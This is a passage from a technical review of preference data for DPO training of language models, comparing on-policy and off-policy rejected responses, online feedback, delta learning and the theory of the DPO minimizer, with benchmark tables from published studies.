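### Pairs that give away their source

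The odd pattern in the 33B model comes mainly from its scores on SuperCLUE-Math. On MATH, all four kinds of pairs raised the score, from 25.7% to between 28.2% and 29.9%. On SuperCLUE-Math, the model scored 79.5% before training and reached 80.2% both when the two answers were on-policy and when they were off-policy. Its score fell to 72.2% with dataset solutions as chosen answers and its own as rejected, and to 74.8% with its own as chosen and Qwen's as rejected. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test questions, but each condition has only one reported result, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

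Style differences within mixed pairs could explain this pattern. If every chosen answer is a textbook solution and every rejected answer is the model's own, the model can tell them apart by style without learning anything about correct mathematics. It may then write more like the textbook, which won't necessarily improve its score on a different test.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs under tighter control. The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used eight answers per prompt, four from the model itself and four from other models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and every experiment ran plain DPO for one epoch on 30,000 pairs. Taking every chosen answer from one source and every rejected answer from the other gave worse results than mixing the two sources among both chosen and rejected answers. This was true whichever source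 supplied the chosen answers, and *AIR* attributes it to the same kind of shortcut.

This is awkward for a common practice in which developers pair a correct reference solution with the model's own wrong answer. Pan and colleagues raise a further doubt about it. They prove that if the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy, DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses. The reason is easiest to see at the first update, when every pair has the same weight. The average push from samples of the policy against itself is then zero:

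$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The pushes from the rejected samples therefore cancel on average, leaving only the upward push on the chosen response. This holds only if the rejected responses are sampled from the model without selection. If a judge picks the worst of several responses, bad responses are over-represented and training pushes them down on average. So a rejected response is informative because it is worse than the model's usual output, not because it is on-policy.

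### Online feedback and the quality of the labels

Some of the largest reported gains come from training that draws new samples throughout. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google model, in two ways. Offline DPO used existing datasets of human preferences between responses from other models. Online DPO sampled two responses from the current policy at every step, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. Human raters then compared the two trained models:

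| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summarization task, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. The harmlessness result comes from comparing typical responses, so it provides little evidence about failures too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

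The two models also learned from different labels, with offline DPO using human labels and online DPO using PaLM 2-L's. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller labellers, using Gemini Pro as the judge. Online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as the labeller, 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. On-policy responses with weak labels therefore lost to off-policy responses with human labels. How strong the labeller must be depends on the task and the model. When a larger policy was trained for helpfulness, online DPO won 59.4% of comparisons even with PaLM 2-XS as the labeller.

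In a 2026 experiment on the same summarization task, Kim and colleagues removed the difference in labels by taking all labels from the same reward scores. They compared five on-policy rounds with five epochs on the pairs from the first round. The model that received new pairs kept improving and reached clearly higher win rates and rewards. The model with the fixed pairs stopped improving early and got worse after the first epoch. The fixed pairs were on-policy when training began, so the experiment shows the value of new samples more than the value of avoiding another model's responses. The model trained in rounds also saw five times as many distinct pairs, which may explain some of its lead.

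### Testing explanations for the online advantage

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why online training outperforms offline training in a set-up where it had no additional preference data. They relabelled four public datasets using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For online training, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new samples from the policy. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used IPO, a relative of DPO that moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.

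The comparison was made at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, since a policy that has moved further from that model has had more chance to improve and also more chance to exploit errors in its labels. Online training did better than offline training at most distances and had a higher peak on all four datasets. The online results came from one group of settings, while the offline results pooled several learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

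Coverage alone could not explain the gap between online and offline training. A policy that changes during training produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline on the result. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled version had the same prompts, responses and labels, yet it did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of chatbot conversations, it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be somewhat stale, but performance fell once the order was thoroughly mixed.

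They then tested whether the offline data were too poor. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly and did no better than training on the original data. Two excellent responses may differ too little for the model to learn much, so they also paired responses from the final policy with ones from an earlier stage of the online run. The greater contrast did not help. Results improved when they paired responses from that earlier stage with responses from the SFT model, the model about to be trained. The SFT responses would usually lose these comparisons, so most of the rejected responses were probably on-policy. Even so, these pairs were not consistently better than the original dataset, which was already close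 to the SFT model's own output because the model had learned to imitate it.

Policies that are better at recognizing good responses do not necessarily write better ones. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can act as a classifier that prefers whichever response has the higher log-ratio. Offline policies picked the better response in the preference dataset 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies stayed below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Likelihood displacement was also worst in offline training, where the winning responses lost the most probability. Many developers monitor classification accuracy during DPO, but a high value does not show that the model has stopped producing the rejected behaviour.

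Two other experiments by Tang and colleagues limit this conclusion. When they replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, shuffled online data matched online training. The order of the data mattered much less for this loss than for IPO, which pushes down rejected responses. This fits the argument that improbable rejected responses cause the damage. And as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the disadvantage of shuffled data shrank on two of the three tasks. They did not test even the leading models of 2024, so their rejection of coverage as an explanation may not hold for current leading models.

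### Smaller gains in later comparisons

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, tested on-policy data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same prompts throughout and GPT-4o rating all the responses. Adding on-policy data raised the average benchmark score compared with pairs made entirely from other models' responses. However, each "strictly on-policy" pair contained one response from the SFT model and one from another model, and the ratings decided which was chosen. The experiment therefore supports including the model's own responses in the data, but not specifically as the rejected responses. In the final mix for this model, the dataset labelled on-policy supplied 19,444 of 271,409 pairs, about 7%.

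*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the training algorithm fixed and changed only the source of the data. On-policy pairs helped mainly on tasks with objectively right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. This agrees with the small gap that Tang and colleagues found on chatbot conversations, but not with the large gains in summarization.

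The quality of the responses can also matter more than their source. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that Mistral-Base reached a much higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs from the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own pairs. On-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through more post-training. Other studies have found that rejected responses from another model can be enough, and that the best source changes during training.

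Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, carried out a more recent comparison in seven languages. They used 20,000 prompts in each language, sampled 64 responses to each, and scored them with one reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one was the response nearest to two standard deviations below the mean, as Xiao and colleagues had recommended. They trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and then, for the off-policy version, on responses from the smaller aya-3B. These are the changes in the average benchmark score after training on all the languages together:

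| Language | On-policy pairs | Off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Off-policy pairs never raised a score by more than 1.7 points, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the benefit requires on-policy data. But the on-policy gains in this table are small too. On-policy pairs did better than off-policy pairs in five of the seven languages, with an average gain of 0.4 points compared with 0.2. With a separate model for each language, on-policy pairs produced a larger best gain, 3.6 points in Italian, but also lowered the Spanish score by 1.3.

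They also argue that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not, but this design cannot establish that. The off-policy generator was a third the size of the trained model. They sampled from it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B, so its 64 responses would have been much more alike and the pairs would have had less contrast. In a further test on Danish tasks, training on fixed on-policy pairs gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, so new samples do not automatically help when a fixed reward model judges them.

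### Making the chosen response on-policy

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the other response in the pair. They wanted to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from describing things that are not in the picture. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe an image and GPT-4V correct the false sentences with as few changes as possible. LLaVA-1.5's original description was the rejected response. The chosen responses were the corrected version and a reference answer from an existing dataset.

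The model gave many of the corrections a low probability. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on the chosen responses first, so that they became likely outputs, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. With 4,800 training examples, this roughly halved the share of responses containing a hallucination on the AMBER benchmark:

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
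|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| DPO alone | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT alone | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Yang and colleagues credit the improvement to bringing the chosen responses on-policy. But the SFT stage also gives the model more training on good answers, and it has a large effect on its own. For the 7B model, DPO alone removes 12.1 points and SFT alone removes 11.5. Together they remove 23.1, slightly less than the sum, so their effects could be independent. For the 13B model, the combination removes 19.0 points, more than the 14.7 from adding their separate effects, which is better evidence that SFT makes DPO more effective. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar SFT stage to approximate on-policy training and reports that, without it, DPO converges slowly on pairs gathered for a different model.

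Both arms of the LLaVA experiment used the model's own outputs as rejected responses, so the experiment doesn't test whether their source matters. Yang and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones, POVID and HALVA, which insert false details into a correct description and use the result as the rejected response. These barely changed the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER, which ended at 34.3% with POVID and 32.2% with HALVA. RLAIF-V, which takes both responses from the model, reduced it to 16.2%. Yang and colleagues argue that training on inserted errors doesn't correct the errors the model usually makes. This is plausible, and it matters to anyone who writes failures by hand, but the three methods also used different datasets and sources of feedback.

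### Checking a comparison

Before acting on a reported advantage for on-policy pairs, a reader can check whether four things were equal:

- **Prompts.** Developers often drop prompts for which all of the model's answers are equally good or bad. The on-policy set then contains only problems of middling difficulty, and the off-policy set should use the same ones.
- **Labeller.** One judge should label both sets, and it should be about equally accurate on both. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model made more errors as the policy moved away from the data on which the preference model had trained.
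- **Quality of the chosen responses.** A test of the rejected side should use identical chosen responses, because a better answer to imitate can outweigh any effect of the rejected one.
- **Number of pairs.** The count should cover distinct responses as well as training steps, since repeated passes over a small dataset encourage overfitting.

A developer can build such a test from a single pool of responses. For each prompt, the developer would sample responses from the policy and from another model of similar ability, score them all with the same judge, and use the same chosen response in two versions of the dataset. The versions would differ only in whether the rejected response is on-policy or off-policy, with the two rejected responses matched for score and length. Training several times on each version would show whether the difference in results exceeds the ordinary variation between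 runs. To learn about safety, the developer would also have to match the rejected responses by type of failure, because a clumsy sentence and a dangerous instruction can receive the same low score.

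## When rejected responses from other models work as well

Developers have trained strong open models on preference pairs in which other models wrote both responses. If such pairs work as well as on-policy ones, developers can avoid repeatedly sampling from their own model and judging the results. There is some theoretical reason to expect the pairs to work as well, and large experiments support this. But these experiments mostly measured average benchmark scores, which can rise while a particular failure stays as common as before.

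### The policy that minimizes the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones, and suppose that each pair consists of independent draws from the two. The DPO loss is then lowest for

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

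To see why, take any two responses $a$ and $b$. A pair has $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the share in which $a$ is the chosen response is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\left( \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)} \right)$$

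This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. DPO fits its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to that quantity, and solving for $\pi$ gives the result.

The formula depends on how often each response appears among the chosen and rejected ones, but not on who wrote it. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen side usually matters more. Two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly among responses that are rare on the chosen side, and the ratio for those responses will be close to zero either way. An example with $\beta = 1$ shows both the strength of this argument and its limit:

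| Response | Reference | Chosen | Rejected, set 1 | Rejected, set 2 | Result, set 1 | Result, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Failure A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Failure B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The good answer ends up equally probable with either set, so a test of average quality would not show a difference between the two models. But failure B is 14 times as common in the model trained on set 1, which matters a great deal if B is dangerous and hardly at all if both failures are clumsy phrases.

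Pan and colleagues treat the quality of the chosen responses as an upper limit on what DPO can achieve. The formula supports this if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the result is then $\pi_w$. But at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. A response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its reference probability multiplied by 1,024 before normalization, so the minimizer can go well beyond the chosen responses. Real training stops after one or two passes through the data and moves only part of the way to the minimizer.

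### When the model's own samples add almost nothing

DPO comes close to SFT when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh, unselected on-policy samples, because the gradient terms from the rejected samples average to zero at the first update. Pan and colleagues' theorem extends this to later updates by replacing the DPO weight $\sigma(z)$, where $z = \hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w$, with its approximation near zero, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$.

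The constant $\tfrac{1}{2}$ weights all pairs equally, so the rejected side still averages to zero and only the push towards the chosen responses remains. The $\tfrac{z}{4}$ part multiplies each rejected response's gradient by its own implicit reward, and this product does not average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat{r}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \beta\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

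The rejected responses therefore contribute only a pull back towards the reference model. Apart from a small change in the strength of the push on the chosen responses, the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \left( -\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

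The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss on the chosen responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty's coefficient is only 0.05.

The approximation works while the margin is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios, the true weight is 0.378 and the approximation gives 0.375. With a gap of 30, the true weight is 0.047 but the approximation gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign. In a 300-token response, an average change of 0.1 per token is enough to produce that gap. The theorem is therefore more accurate early in training than late.

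It also fails if a judge selects the rejected responses. If the judge picks the worst of five samples, the lowest-ranked responses get five times their usual weight. Plain samples have no average effect at the first update, so we can subtract their weight of 1. This leaves the lowest-ranked responses with a net weight of 4, which pushes their probability down. The best responses are never rejected, so their net weight is −1, which pushes their probability up. The push changes from downward to upward about a third of the way up the ranking.

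Keeping only wrong answers is another form of selection. If $W$ is the set of wrong answers to a prompt, the average gradient over the policy's own wrong answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in W\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(W \mid x)$$

At the first update, training against these samples therefore directly lowers the total probability of a wrong answer. So the theorem applies when a developer pairs a reference solution with whatever the model produces, but not when the developer first checks that the model's answer is wrong.

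### Changing the quality of one response

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but no preference training. For each prompt, they took five responses from public datasets and Mistral models and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained on different combinations of ranks, with $\beta = 0.1$, and averaged the results over three runs. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% before training to the following levels:

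| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. The average reward score varied more for the rejected responses (5.3 points) than for the chosen ones (4.0), so the win rate changed about five times as much per point of reward on the chosen side. In a further test with identical chosen responses, nearly halving the score gap between chosen and rejected responses lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points.

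These results show that the quality of the rejected response has a modest effect on average performance. They are weaker evidence about whether its source matters, because the experiment did not compare the model's own responses with responses of similar quality from elsewhere.

To check the SFT theorem, Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as chosen and drew rejected ones from the current policy during training. This online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on four other benchmarks, as the theorem predicts.

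Pairing the best responses with the fixed worst ones gave a win rate of 36.5% on UltraFeedback, slightly lower than online DPO's, but higher scores on the other four benchmarks. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The pairing scored 62.2 there, and online DPO scored 58.0. A bad response from another model can therefore be more useful than an unselected one from the model itself.

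In another experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs with pairs that contained an on-policy response, which raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% gave 39.2%. To build each new pair, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and took the one with the highest score. If it beat the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise it replaced the existing rejected response. Some of the gain may therefore come from better chosen responses rather than from on-policy rejected ones.

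With lower-quality chosen responses, the reported gain from 10% on-policy pairs was 1.9 points, from 25.8% to 27.7%. But the 25.8% baseline matches the score of the run with "low" chosen responses, whereas the mixed data used "medium" ones. Compared with the medium run's 26.7%, the gain is 1.0 point.

### Learning from the difference between two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could write a better response than either. They demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial skill, writing as many bold section headings as possible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections per response on average. The researchers trained it on responses with fixed numbers of sections:

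| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses reduced the number of sections it wrote, but training it to prefer three sections to two made it turn almost every word into a heading. The minimizer formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose section counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then grows by a factor of 1.5 with each extra section, and the minimizer has a mean of $5.9 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 8.9 for $\beta = 1$ and about 340 for $\beta = 0.1$. In the experiment, no training response had more than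 three sections, so the model extrapolated from the contrast.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general post-training. They took about 265,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 preference dataset and had two small models answer each one. They always labeled the response from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct as chosen and the one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct as rejected, without having a judge compare them. They later had GPT-4o label the pairs, and its labels matched this rule 80.5% of the time.

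Training on these pairs raised the average score of Tulu-3-8B-SFT on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 57.5. The original Tulu 3 data, which used much larger models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them, gave 63.0. However, the original pairs were mostly off-policy too, so the experiment compares an off-policy dataset made with small models to one made with much larger models.

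Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference should be by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. They measured the quality gap using GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale. Gains grew with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model, made the 8B model worse. Their rejected responses were probably better than most of what the 8B model could write. During training, the model became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected responses.

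A theorem about a simpler model, logistic regression, explains why two weak teachers can help a stronger student. The student and both teachers are vectors in a high-dimensional space, and a vector's accuracy depends on its angle to the correct vector $\theta^*$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

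where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Because $\theta_c$ is closer to $\theta^*$, this difference has a positive component along $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are poor. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors and do not reinforce them. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would help if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

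But the improvement in that example is small. If the teachers' errors are independent, the student reaches at most about 80.2% before those errors outweigh the benefit. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which would cancel in the subtraction and allow a larger gain.

In the same geometry, the student's vector has a component along $\theta^*$ and an error component perpendicular to it. Training lengthens the first but leaves the second unchanged if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. The student then becomes more accurate because its errors, though uncorrected, are a smaller part of the whole vector.

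### Olmo 3's preference data

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used delta learning to train open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected 200,000 prompts for the "Think" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. They filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because an error there might provide a useful contrast. They took this approach partly because the earlier Tulu 3 method requires responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models had publicly visible reasoning.

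A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This time the chosen responses came from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the extra SFT failed because these responses were worse than the ones the model had already learned from during SFT.

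The developers followed DPO with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and received rewards for its own answers, mostly from automatic checks. They compared the stages on the 7B model, with one evaluation run for each:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
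| All three | 74.1 | 82.3 |

DPO on other models' responses raised the average score but slightly reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Training on the model's own answers more than made up for that loss, so the two kinds of data were complementary in this pipeline. The comparison doesn't include DPO with rejected responses from Olmo itself, so it can't show whether those would have worked better than responses from Qwen3 0.6B.

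For the "Instruct" versions, which answer directly, the developers could use a wider pool of models. They added pairs that a language model judged, and report that these and the delta-learning pairs each brought gains that the other did not.

### The ideal distribution of rejected responses

Researchers disagree about whether a rejected response should be much worse than the chosen one or only slightly different. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach this by asking which rejected responses would lead DPO exactly to a desired target policy $\pi^*$. If the chosen responses are samples from the reference model, their answer is

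$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta}$$

They justify the assumption by noting that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. The derivation also requires enough data to cover every possible response. Setting $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in Pan and colleagues' minimizer and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the same formula, although Won and colleagues derived it differently.

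The ideal rejected responses are close to plain samples from the reference model, with a mild tilt towards whatever the target policy should avoid. Suppose the reference model produces a failure once in 1,000 responses and the target is once in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt is $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$, so in 100,000 pairs the failure should appear about 200 times as a rejected response and 100 times as a chosen one. This small difference is enough for a thousandfold reduction because the exponent of $1/\beta$ in the minimizer turns a ratio of 2 into a factor of about 1,000.

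Won and colleagues confirmed the formula with artificial policies that chose among a fixed set of classes. They built the target policy first, computed the ideal rejected distribution from it and sampled pairs. DPO recovered the target more closely than four other preference losses did. A developer training a language model cannot follow this procedure directly, because it requires the target policy's probabilities and that policy does not exist yet.

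The formula looks like an argument for on-policy rejected responses, but only because the chosen responses are on-policy too. Solving the minimizer without that assumption gives

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta}$$

The rejected responses should therefore resemble the chosen ones, whatever their source, and differ mainly in the behaviour that training is meant to change. This may explain why pairs of Qwen models work well, while pairing a model's own responses with those of an unrelated model often does not. Olmo 3's very unequal pair shows, though, that good benchmark results do not require a close match.

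### General improvement and particular errors

This also helps explain why two experiments seem to conflict. Yan and colleagues found that pairing chosen answers from Baichuan models with rejected ones from Qwen1.5-7B lowered the 13B Baichuan model's mathematics score. Geng and colleagues also paired on-policy chosen responses with off-policy rejected ones, but the average score of their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Their rejected responses came from the 3B model of the same family, so the two responses in each pair probably differed more in quality and less in style.

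Chosen and rejected responses from two outside models can help raise a student's average score, because most models improve in similar ways. A larger model tends to make fewer arithmetic mistakes and give more detail than a smaller one in the same family, and the student can learn to do the same. But another model's rejected responses help correct a particular error of the student's only if that model makes the error more often than the source of the chosen responses does.

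Safety does not always improve with general ability. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on three benchmarks where higher scores are better. Tulu-3-8B-SFT started with an average of 90.1:

| Training pairs | Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
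| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |

The Qwen 3B pairs, which gave the best general benchmark results, did the most damage. Refusals of plainly worded unsafe requests hardly changed, so a simple refusal test would have missed it. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pairs favored less resistant responses because the larger Qwen model, which supplied the chosen responses, was less resistant than the smaller one. But resistance also fell by 8 points with the Llama pairs, where the chosen responses came from the more resistant model. The researchers suspect that the prompts, taken from the Tulu 3 dataset, contributed to the decline, since training on the original Tulu 3 pairs also reduced resistance, to 79.1. A developer can check in advance which of two outside models is safer, but choosing the safer one's responses does not guarantee a safer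 model, as the Llama result shows.

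## Deciding when and how often to draw new samples

Pairs from other models sometimes work just as well, so a developer needs to know when fresh on-policy samples are worth drawing. Theories of why fresh samples help suggest ways to decide, but these theories mostly concern average quality.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering training

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefit by looking at how training moves probability. Let $q$ be the target policy and $p$ the current one. Imitating responses from the target minimizes the forward KL divergence, while reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples minimizes the reverse:

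$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The forward divergence is large if the policy gives low probability to any response that is likely under the target. Minimizing it is called mode-covering, because the policy has to spread its probability over all the good responses. The reverse divergence is large if the policy gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the target, but missing some of the good ones increases it only slightly. Minimizing it is called mode-seeking, because the policy can concentrate its probability on a few good responses.

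A model that can represent the target exactly would reach it either way, but training usually stops long before that. If each response has its own logit, one step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i^{\text{forward}} = \eta\,(q_i - p_i), \qquad \Delta z_i^{\text{reverse}} = \eta\, p_i \left[ \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \right]$$

Here is the effect of one step with $\eta = 1$ on four responses:

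| Response | Before | Target | After mode-covering step | After mode-seeking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer A | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.481 | 0.691 |
| Good answer B | 0.020 | 0.490 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.670 | 0.019 | 0.463 | 0.276 |
| Dangerous answer | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0131 | 0.0103 |

The mode-seeking step raises the total probability of a good answer from 0.32 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 for the mode-covering step. Nearly all of the mode-seeking increase goes to A. The reverse formula contains the factor $p_i$ because the policy learns from its own samples, and B rarely appears in them. The same factor keeps the dangerous answer's logit almost unchanged. That answer should become ten times rarer, but it ends up slightly more common after either step.

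Tajwar and colleagues also class offline DPO as mode-seeking, because of what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. This helps when the model's most likely response is good. Tajwar and colleagues' proof for offline DPO is fairly weak. It shows that, for some dataset, lowering the probability of rejected responses separates them from chosen ones at least as fast as imitation does, but it doesn't show that DPO minimizes the reverse divergence.

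### When good responses are unlikely

The theory predicts that fresh samples matter most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. Training makes better responses more common, so each new batch contains more of them, while an old batch still reflects the original policy.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of sampling frequency on language models, using artificial rewards based on response length. In one task, the shortest response was the best, but the reference model rarely wrote short ones. PPO learned to produce short responses sooner when it drew small batches often than when it drew large batches and trained on increasingly stale samples. Sampling frequency made little difference in another task, where the ideal length was the dataset average, which the reference model already tended to produce.

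How closely the preference data matches the reference model also matters. In a third task, short responses were again best, but the researchers cut most of the responses in the preference data so that they no longer resembled the model's own. Frequent sampling then had a larger advantage. On-policy DPO did better than offline DPO and PPO on both short-response tasks, while all the methods performed similarly on the average-length task.

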